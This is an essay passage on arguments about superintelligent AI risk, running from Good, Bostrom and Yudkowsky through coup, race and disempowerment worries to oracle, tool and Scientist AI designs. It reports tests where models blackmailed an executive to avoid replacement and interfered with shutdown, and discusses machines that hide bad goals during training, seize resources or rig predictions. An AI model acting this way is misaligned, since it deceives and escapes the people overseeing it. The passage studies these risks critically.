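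Good ended up close to this view. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, he wrote a biographical note that nobody read out at the ceremony. After his death, his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave it to the filmmaker James Barrat, who quotes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He called people "lemmings" and wrote that international competition meant they could not prevent the machines from taking over.

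The IEEE Computer Society's long profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, does not include the remark, so the evidence for it is Barrat's transcription. Barrat is careless about some details. He says Good was born in 1915, for example, while the profile gives December 1916. But he quotes the note at length, and it repeats a line about the *deus ex machina* from the 1965 paper, so there is little reason to doubt his transcription.

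Barrat calls this a U-turn, which overstates the change a little. Good had already mentioned extermination in 1958, and in 1965 he wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He later changed his guess about the odds, citing rivalry between countries, but he still hadn't explained why machines that had taken over would want to exterminate people.

### A motive for the machine

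Bostrom supplied the missing motive in a paper of 2012, and his book *Superintelligence* made the argument widely known two years later. Its bluntest statement is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI. They argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

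1. A machine can be extremely capable and have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.
3. Training does not fix a machine's goals precisely, so a very capable machine may well end up misaligned.
4. If the machine is far more capable than people, they will not be able to correct the mistake afterwards.

All four have to hold, so someone who gives each of them a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, should put the whole at about 41 per cent. That is well below the certainty expressed in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but still a much higher risk than most people would accept on a flight.

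The first claim is the "orthogonality thesis". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a machine of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Many people feel that a mind that clever would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he will always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might be excellent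 at getting what it wants without understanding them.

This reply works, largely because Bostrom defined intelligence in a way that makes it work. But that limits the thesis to a claim about which machines are possible. It removes a reason for feeling safe without giving a reason to expect a machine that counts sand. Bostrom added that a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was reasonable in 2012, but engineers have since made their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing. Such a system can discuss kindness at length, and nobody has found it easier to give it the goal of calculating pi than to give it human values. It might have picked up human values from its training, or only the ability to describe them.

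### Resources, and not being stopped

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. Animals evolved that desire because those that did not mind dying left fewer descendants, but a machine need not have gone through similar selection.

Bostrom agrees that a machine might place no value on its own survival, but he argues that survival would still be useful to it. A machine whose goal is to keep a reservoir clean for ten years will fail if someone switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, since it would stop cleaning the reservoir if it no longer had that goal. For similar reasons, it would benefit from becoming more intelligent and acquiring better technology, more energy and more matter. Bostrom notes that human beings might be threats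 to such a machine, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

So LeCun's objection fails as an answer to Bostrom, but it does show how much depends on the kind of goal a machine has. A machine whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to resist being turned off afterwards. Bostrom himself notes that a machine with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and that one surrounded by equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by seizing resources. People are an example of capable agents who mostly don't try to acquire everything.

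A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it looks, though. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again. Suppose its doubt about the count starts at one in a thousand and each check halves it. The tenth check reduces the doubt by only about one in a million, but a machine with no other use for its time keeps checking because even that is a gain.

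A small penalty for each check seems to solve the problem. If the machine subtracted a millionth of the paperclips' value for each check, it would stop after nine. Bostrom says his case assumes that checking has no relevant downside. A machine that gave a little weight to effort, or to leaving other people's things alone, would behave differently from the ones in his examples. But its makers would have to build in that weight and get it right for situations they had not thought of.

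### A machine that only wants to be right

Even an oracle that only answers questions could be dangerous if its sole goal were to give as many correct answers as possible, now and in the future. Bostrom's pi machine is a very simple oracle of this sort, since each digit it calculates is the right answer to a question. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine could always use more hardware to calculate more of them. If it ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying the human species than by cooperating with it, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

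Harder questions need more computing. Suppose an oracle answers a question by looking ahead through possible events, each of which can lead to thirty others. Looking two steps further then takes 900 times as much computing, and four steps further takes 810,000 times as much. An oracle that kept trying to look a little further ahead would always need more computers.

The machine could also make the questions easier to answer. Suppose people regularly ask it who will win a close election, and the favourite always has a 60 per cent chance, with the rest down to luck. A machine that only watches will be right about 60 per cent of the time, however clever it is, whereas one that can influence the result can be right every time. Improving the forecast and fixing the election both serve the goal of answering correctly, and the machine might do some of the fixing merely by answering, since some predictions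 are self-fulfilling. More generally, an orderly world, or one without people, would be much easier to predict than a world full of people who change their minds.

People who ask for an oracle don't want one that would take over a data centre or rig a vote to answer better. Builders should prefer a machine that cares only about answering the present question as well as it can with the computers it already has. A machine with this modest goal would gain nothing from such actions. On this argument, the oracle is dangerous only if it has the greedy version of the goal, but the two versions could look exactly alike during training.

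### What training leaves open

Engineers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well on many examples, not by writing a goal into it. The greedy oracle and the modest one would give the same reply, and get the same score, on any question whose answer neither could influence and for which both had enough computing power. The engineers therefore can't tell from the score which of the two they have made.

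*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two ways an AI system can depart from what its designers intended. It may follow its instructions literally but violate their intention, or it may appear aligned during training and act on other priorities once it is in use and capable enough. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who enjoy sex, invented contraception, and mostly don't care what evolution selected them for, even though they understand it.

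But perhaps goals need only be roughly right. Parents can't specify their children's values either, and very few children grow up to be murderers. Joe Carlsmith puts the question well in the title of his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", which is listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* If fairly human-like motivations are safe enough, ordinary training might be sufficient.

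People who fear the machine can reply that children start with a human nature like their parents', and that no child becomes far more powerful than everyone else put together. They can add that good behaviour proves little, because a capable machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while people could still change it. That is a fair point about machines, but it makes the theory hard to test. If bad behaviour counts as evidence of bad goals and good behaviour doesn't count against them, it is hard to say what would. Another critique on the same list, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

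Tests on actual models are therefore useful, though they can't settle the matter. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of sixteen models from several companies. Each model handled email for an invented firm and had a harmless business goal. From the emails it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

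The researchers designed the story so that the model had few other ways to protect its position, so these figures are little evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. The models might also have recognised the plot as contrived and played along. To check this, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that the model was not merely playing along, if one can trust what it writes about its own beliefs.

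A test by Palisade Research, also in 2025, addressed LeCun's question more directly. The researchers gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The drop suggests that in most of the 79 runs the model thought the user most wanted the problems finished. The 7 runs with the explicit instruction are harder to explain that way.

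Both results show that models without an evolved fear of death will sometimes act to avoid being stopped when stopping would interfere with a task, as Bostrom's second step predicts. Neither shows a model with a lasting ambition of its own. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that serious misbehaviour can involve real companies, not just invented ones.

### No second attempt

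Engineers usually make things safe by learning from accidents, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody would be in a position to learn from an existential catastrophe. If the machine were weak enough for people to survive the errors, ordinary misalignment would be a nuisance they could fix by trial and error.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a conflict with a superintelligence to be as one-sided as a game between the best human player and a modern chess program. The comparison explains why someone can be confident of losing without being able to say how, since a player who could predict the program's winning moves would be as good as the program.

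Chess is a favorable setting for a program, though, because both sides start with equal pieces, see the whole board and know the rules without having to run experiments. A decent amateur will beat a program that has only a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. A new machine would begin with only what people had given it, and Amodei's point that experiments take time applies to its plans as much as to its cures. But people have good reason to give a useful machine plenty to work with, as Good's operators did.

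Vinge thought that a superintelligent machine might differ from people as people differ from dogs, whereas people tend to imagine a human mind running very fast. A thousand years of dog life might never produce one human insight. If he is right, neither chess nor anything else is a good guide to what the machine could do, and the arguments of those who are sure it would win are unreliable too.

According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last leaves the most room for hope. Weaker systems with bad goals will probably act on them and fail, and people can study the failures. Yet a lesson learned from a system too weak to succeed may not hold for one that is strong enough. If abilities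 grow slowly, there should be many such lessons, each from a system only a little weaker than the next, but there might be hardly any in the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

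## The fearful reading when the machine obeys: owners, rivals and dependence

Suppose engineers overcome all these difficulties and build an oracle that tells the truth, does what its owners ask and has no misaligned goals. It could still help bring about a dystopia, because an obedient oracle would also carry out harmful orders. A few people might use it to rule everyone else, or rival countries might each rush to build one for fear of the other. Even if nobody does anything wicked, people might hand over one job after another until no institution has much reason to care what they want.

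### Whoever asks the questions

A truthful oracle would answer a general planning a coup as accurately as it would answer a doctor choosing a drug. It would tell the general which officers will join him and which bridges to hold, and with those answers he might seize the presidency overnight.

The writer C. Maxwell Cade considered the same problem among nations in 1966. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, Cade argued that any nation that paid for a machine of superhuman thinking ability would want to use it fully, which meant letting it make major policy decisions. Limiting the machine's data would make those decisions worse, but without limits, control of the country would "virtually be surrendered to the judgment of the robot". Cade thought nations would have little choice, because one led by a superior and unemotional intelligence would soon dominate the world. The others could accept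 "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a nation that already had them. He expected this to end in a single worldwide dictatorship.

Cade did not separate the machine's power from its owner's. A prime minister who always takes the machine's advice has given up his judgement, but he still chooses the question. He can ask how to reduce infant mortality or how to win every future election. If the machine is docile, the dictator at the end of Cade's argument would be whoever asks the questions. Cade also moved quickly from good advice to world domination. Advice doesn't supply steel or soldiers, and a nation a few months ahead might gain little before the others caught up. But a few months could be enough if the machine was designing its own successors and each arrived sooner than the last.

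Inside a country, would-be dictators have always needed help. Soldiers have to fire, clerks have to process the orders, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, and they named three mechanisms:

- A leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
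- Somebody who helps to build AI systems gives them a secret loyalty, and the government or army then adopts them in the belief that they serve the law.
- A small group keeps for itself the AI abilities that help most in a coup, such as planning strategy, designing weapons and breaking into computers.

Truthfulness protects against secret loyalties, because anyone free to question a truthful machine can find out whom it serves. That protection is lost if only the owner is allowed to question it. Truthfulness also doesn't stop a president from openly ordering the army's machines to obey him, or a company from keeping its best system to itself. Even a system that only answers questions could help a plotter, who would still need people to carry out its advice, but perhaps far fewer.

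The usual reply is to limit by law what the oracle may do for anyone. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to forbid their systems from helping with coups, auditors to check the systems for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful abilities.

These limits take away some of the docility that Good asked for. A machine that won't help the president arrest judges sometimes disobeys the president, and somebody has to decide in advance which orders it will refuse. Its makers would be writing part of a constitution without having been elected. They would also have to make the limits hard to remove, since a plotter would start by ordering their removal, but then any mistakes in them would be hard to correct. A loyal defence minister has as much need as the general to ask which officers might join a coup, so a rule about questions won't work unless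 the machine also knows who is asking and why. Wider access makes it harder for one group to get ahead of everyone else, but it also gives more people the means to make a bioweapon.

### Two machines

Cade's nations build their machines because they fear each other's machines. Good had hoped that American and Russian oracles would avoid a conflict by connecting themselves into one. With close enough communication, he thought, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". But an obedient combined machine would still have to follow someone's orders. An obedient American oracle would merge with a Russian one only if its owners told it to, and they would be unlikely to do that before both sides agreed on who would command the combined machine. That agreement would cover most of what a world government would have to settle. Good's peaceful merger therefore requires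 either that politicians have already made peace or that the machines merge without permission.

D. F. Jones imagined machines of the second kind in his novel *Colossus* (1966). An American president gives the computer Colossus irreversible control of his nuclear weapons, because he thinks a logical machine without emotions will keep the world safer than he can. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and each machine asks its makers for a link to the other. Once connected, they exchange scientific theories too fast for anybody to follow. Both governments, worried about their military secrets, cut the link. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the link is restored. By the end the machines have merged their interests, much as Good hoped, and they rule the world, with Colossus telling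 its designer that in time he will come to love it.

Colossus is hardly docile, so the novel doesn't show what an obedient oracle would do. But people in it give up control because of their rivals, before any machine disobeys them. They make the computer impregnable, which may deter an enemy but also keeps its owners out.

### The decision to start

In October 2026, people at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argued about whether the race towards recursive self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) worked out when the race fits this description.

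In his model, two players, A and B, each decide whether to start the process. They could be companies or countries. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever starts and nothing to the other, and it does an expected damage of *r* to both. It doesn't matter to the model whether the damage comes from a machine that disobeys or from one that obeys the wrong person. In the first version the damage adds up, so that each player suffers 2*r* if both start. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's:

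| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A refrains | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets 1 − 2*r* by starting and −*r* by refraining. If B refrains, A gets 1 − *r* by starting and 0 by refraining. Starting makes A better off by 1 − *r* in both cases, so A should start whenever *r* is below 1, and the same goes for B. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is less than the 0 each would get if both refrained when *r* is above ½. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1. At ¾, for example, both players start and each loses ½. When *r* is below ½, both gain from starting. When *r* is above 1, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

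In the second version, a second process adds no risk, perhaps because either every such process would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. If both players start, each now gets 1 − *r*, and the other payoffs stay the same. This is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is below 1, both players start and both are better off. If *r* is above 1, each player does best to refrain if the other refrains, but to start if the other starts, because starting then brings the benefit without adding risk. Game theorists call this second case a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan.

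Conitzer prefers to compare it to a house shared by two neighbours who both like candles. The house may be made of extremely flammable material, and if it is, a candle lit by either neighbour will burn the whole house down. Neither would take that risk if he lived alone, but if one is going to light his candles anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting his own. Conitzer thinks people could drift into this situation out of habit, after lighting small, fairly safe candles for years before the shops began to sell only huge ones.

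He expects the truth to lie between his two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ⅔ and 1 and a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, starting is never worthwhile.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to refrain is useless unless somebody can enforce it, because each player gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, reassurance may be enough, because each player wants to keep the promise as long as the other does. The common excuse that a rival will do it anyway therefore works in a Stag Hunt only if the rival is likely enough to start. In the house with the candles, refraining is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival starts is less than 1 − 1/*r*, which is one in three when *r* is 1.5 and nine in ten when *r* is 10. The greater a company thinks the danger is, the surer it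 has to be that a rival will start before it can use the excuse.

The model leaves out Cade's worry that nations that refrain will fall under the power of those that don't. Conitzer writes that it makes no difference to his argument whether a rival's success is good or bad for the other player. That is right if the other player loses the same amount whether or not it starts too, but Cade's loss falls only on those who refrain. Suppose this loss is 2 in the version of the model where damage adds up, with *r* at 1.5. Without Cade's loss, neither player has a reason to start. With it, a player whose rival starts gets −3.5 by refraining and −2 by starting, so it starts. Fear that an enemy will have an obedient oracle can therefore cause a race that would otherwise make no sense.

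Shared international control would remove the rival, which is why Good wanted a single oracle under the United Nations. But nobody would have a second oracle with which to check the first one's answers or resist its owners, and anybody who took over the controlling body would take over everything. Governments could instead agree not to start, but they would have to define what counts as starting. Conitzer admits there may be no single button to press, although he thinks people could create one by drawing a clear red line. Governments would then need a way to detect anyone who crossed it in secret.

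Others would rather have many competing oracles, so that no owner can dominate. Competition does harm too, at least if the damage adds up. If all *n* players start, each gets 1 − *nr*. When *r* is 0.2, two players each end up with 0.6, but ten players each end up with −1, and each of the ten still does better by starting than by standing aside. Adding competitors to prevent tyranny can therefore turn a race that benefits all its players into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

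### No longer needed

Even if an oracle had no rivals and decent owners, people could still lose control of their lives by relying on it. Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands", his story of machines that protect people from harm too well, after the Second World War and the atomic bombings had made him think about inventions that turn out disastrously despite the best intentions. His characters are no longer allowed to drive a car or use a kitchen knife, and at the end the main one sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. He has lost his sense of purpose, and neither he nor anyone else can make the machines stop, because they need nothing that people could withhold.

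Twenty years later, Arthur C. Clarke was much more cheerful about people nobody needs. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), he predicted that long before the end of the twenty-first century, even a superior person's talents would be as hard to sell as muscle power. Society would have to organise itself around "full unemployment", and boredom would replace war and hunger as the greatest enemy. Everyone would receive a basic income from birth, though Clarke didn't ask why anybody would go on paying it.

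*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why institutions serve people at all. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions can't work without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For over a century about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a selfish ruler will build a school if its pupils later pay more in tax than it cost, and a brutal one still has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on their neighbours.

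If machines can do all this work more cheaply, those reasons disappear even if nobody plots to remove them. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A country with human officers fears a country whose machines decide faster. A school that brings in less tax than it costs survives only if the ruler cares enough about children to fund it. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion in their favour. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask the machine which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and a system that only answers questions could be enough for that.

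Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These states live on oil or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and they tend to be less responsive to them. The evidence is mixed. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the needs that helped to create them. Many countries also pay pensions to people who will never work again, but pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to draw pensions themselves one day. However, every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed no people at all.

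In the milder outcome, people would be comfortable but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the modern states around them. Clarke had a similar arrangement in mind when he recommended studying the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a society whose values they largely reject. They can do so because American courts protect their farms. In the worse outcome, machines that could use land and energy more profitably would outbid people for both, and people would have no such protection.

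The main reply is that people won't accept this decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that speeds the decline and omit feedback that would slow it, such as conflict, organised resistance and changes of mind. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to walk through it.

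This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and act together. They expect resistance to fail, since pressure on one institution spreads to the others and a state with enough AI could break up protests before they became serious. The disagreement is largely about timing, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People who resist early may well succeed, but a slow decline gives them no obvious day to start. Jedlička himself thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, so his alternative to a quiet decline is a future with more upheaval.

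Laws could keep people necessary by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income they produce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest all three but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs the economy, the more a company gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least say. Redistribution also makes citizens depend on the government's goodwill, whereas a government that lives on their taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative.

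Human oversight can become a formality even where the law requires it. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against an AI system that had labelled the defendant "high-risk". If the machine is truthful and more accurate than she is, she will usually decide better by deferring to it, so it is hard to blame her. After twenty years of this, there may be no judges left who know how to decide a case without the machine.

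## The cautious proposal: build a machine that only answers

Much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence is information, such as which molecule will stop a tumour or how to store electricity cheaply, while many of their fears are about actions it might take, such as taking over a data centre. A natural compromise is to build a system that only answers questions and to leave any action to people. This would keep many of the benefits and give a machine with bad goals far fewer ways to pursue them, although a general planning a coup could still ask it for advice.

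Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined this compromise in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They defined an "Oracle AI" as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Restricting what a superintelligence does looked like a narrower problem than giving it the right goals, which had proved harder than researchers expected. They concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

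The definition helps to explain their caution, because it restricts the machine's output but not its inner workings. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi would satisfy it as long as it only printed digits, even if it would seize more computers at the first opportunity. The exception for answering questions is also large, since people consult the machine in order to act on its answers.

### One request to four machines

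In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared answer-only systems, which he too called oracles, with three alternatives. Suppose somebody wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease:

- An *oracle* replies with the structure of a drug, and perhaps how to make it and how likely it is to work. People decide whether to make and test it.
- A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. It might order the chemicals, run the laboratory, organise the trials and deliver the drug.
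- A *sovereign* has a broad and lasting mandate, such as improving human health, and needs no request. It might decide for itself that Alzheimer's comes first, or that malaria does, and nobody has to approve what it does about either.
- A *tool* is software that nobody designed to pursue goals, like a calculator. A chemist might use one to score ten million molecules by how well they stick to a certain protein, and then pick some from the top of the list.

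These divisions are loose. A genie that described its plans and waited for approval would be nearly an oracle, and an oracle could explain to people how to build a genie. Bostrom thought oracles were attractive for safety reasons but left open which kind of system was safest.

He also doubted that tools would stay harmless as they became more powerful. A program that searches an enormous range of solutions may find one that passes the stated test in a way nobody intended. The chemist can safely read her list because everything on it is a molecule. If the program searched for plans to end Alzheimer's instead, the top-ranked plan might end the disease by killing everyone.

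### Letting people choose

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a long criticism of the organization now called MIRI, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had neglected the option of building it as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program is far better than the user at planning routes, but it has no goal that tricking the user would serve.

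Karnofsky thought a much more general system could work in the same way. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A "tool AI" does the same calculation but shows people the best action, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well, and lets them choose. He didn't think of this as an agent locked in a box, because it would have no motive to escape. He also suggested that such a tool could help people make agents safe.

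Yudkowsky replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. His main argument was that maps make the problem look much easier than it is. A driver cares about a few things, mainly time, and can judge a route at a glance. A plan to cure a disease has a vast number of consequences, and the program can display only a few. To pick the ones people would want to know about, it needs a good grasp of what they value, which is a large part of what its builders would need to make a safe agent. The program also does most of the choosing. If it considers a billion plans and displays ten, it has rejected all but one in a hundred million before the user chooses.

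This weakens Karnofsky's proposal but doesn't refute it. A program that leaves out a side effect because it misjudges what matters is dangerous in the way a bad reference book is, but people can ask it further questions or try the plan on a small scale. A program that hides the side effect to get its plan accepted would be much worse, and the difficulty of summarising plans isn't by itself a reason to expect that. Still, users can only ask about the side effects they think of, so their power to choose protects them less the more unfamiliar the plan is.

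### Many services in place of one mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether a superintelligence had to be a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and time. For the Alzheimer's cure, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are poisonous, a third check their work for mistakes, and a fourth design a trial. None of the services would have a plan for the world, but together they might do everything that Good expected from an ultraintelligent machine.

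Services in this arrangement can check each other's work, provided they don't collude. But a collection of services can behave like an agent even when none of its parts does. The accounts department of a tobacco company only keeps accounts, but the company still sells cigarettes. Engineers have also partly moved away from this design since 2019, and a single general model now translates, writes code and answers questions about chemistry. However, companies run many separate copies of it, each with its own task, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind.

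### The Scientist AI

The most developed plan for an answer-only system comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, object that the leading companies are building ever more general agents although nobody knows how to set an agent's goals reliably. Earlier work on oracles mostly asked how to restrict a superintelligence that already had goals. Bengio's group wants to train one that never acquires any, which they call a Scientist AI. It would work like this:

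1. A *world model* proposes theories that might explain the data. Each theory consists of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language.
2. Each theory receives a probability, in proportion to two numbers multiplied together. One is how likely the data would be if the theory were true. The other, the prior, favours simple theories, and it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.
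3. An *inference machine* takes a question, works out what each theory predicts, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. The answer is a probability.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage her patient's liver. One theory is that the drug is harmless, and another is that it harms people with a certain gene. The second takes two more bits to write down, so its prior is a quarter as large, but the results of the drug's trial are four times as likely if it is true. The two theories are therefore equally probable. If the patient's risk is 1 per cent under the first theory and 21 per cent under the second, the machine averages them and answers 11 per cent. Ordinary training might well settle on just one theory, and the doctor might then be told that the risk was 1 per cent.

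No computer can go through every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these steps. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they favour have so far handled only short theories in particular fields. They compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If the drug harms the liver for some third reason that the search never finds, the answer of 11 per cent will be wrong even though it is honest.

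The training data needs special treatment too. A language model learns to continue human writing, including the writing of liars and people with ambitions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a measurement or a proved theorem would enter the Scientist AI's data as a fact, while nearly everything else would enter as a record that somebody said something. The machine would learn from the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" only that someone wrote it. The theories would give a probability that the claim is true.

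### Why it should have no goals

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, state the premise behind the design, which is that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". On their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. The Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, but it could act only by stating probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it should have no goals:

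- Its training compares its answers with a fixed set of data, so it never gains anything from what an answer causes.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the prior, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. (A forecast that people act on can have several self-fulfilling answers, a gap that Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to close.)
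- It starts afresh with every question and keeps no memory in which to carry a plan forward.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable.

These are good reasons to think the ideal version would have no goals. But engineers would be training an approximation, and they can't tell from its training score whether the oracle is greedy or modest. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one anyway.

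All the networks that training could produce can be sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. A network counts as dangerous if using it, even with a filter on its answers, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous network is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if no group starts with more than one dangerous network in a billion, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability is no more than one in a million.

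The proof takes a few lines, but its result depends on the two numbers, *C* and *R*, which nobody can calculate in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training doesn't reward a network for the effects of its answers, so dangerous networks could become common only by accident. They argue that *R* should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the system checks the replies of a mental health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 mistakes in all. If one network in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, one network in 10 to the power of 20,000 makes them all.

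Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. Such an assumption would be unsafe, because one false belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in a hundred underrates the harm that months of flattery can do, roughly one in a hundred may approve the whole set. They expect broad errors of this kind to worsen a network's score, and they require training to include enough questions about harm to expose them. Their expectation seems reasonable for harms much like those in the training data, but less so for new kinds. Researchers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

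### What it would be for

Scientists could also use the system to choose experiments. It would look for the experiment whose result should best show which theory is right, and people would carry it out. With the liver drug, that means testing patients who have the gene, since the two theories' predictions differ most for them. The system would then do part of the work of Amodei's virtual biologist, though only at the speed of human laboratories.

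The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems and dangerous answers of its own. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. Before releasing that figure, it estimates how likely the release is to cause a harm on its designers' list, and compares this with the risk if it gives no answer. If the release carries a 30 per cent chance of such a harm, the system withholds the prediction.

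This guardrail would stop many poisoners, but a refusal can also give away information. Someone who submitted a hundred recipes might learn which were promising by seeing which ones the system refused to judge. The comparison would not reveal this problem, because it uses silence as the safe option. The guardrail also protects the public better from the system's users than from its owners, because the owners decide what goes on the list.

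### What LawZero has done so far

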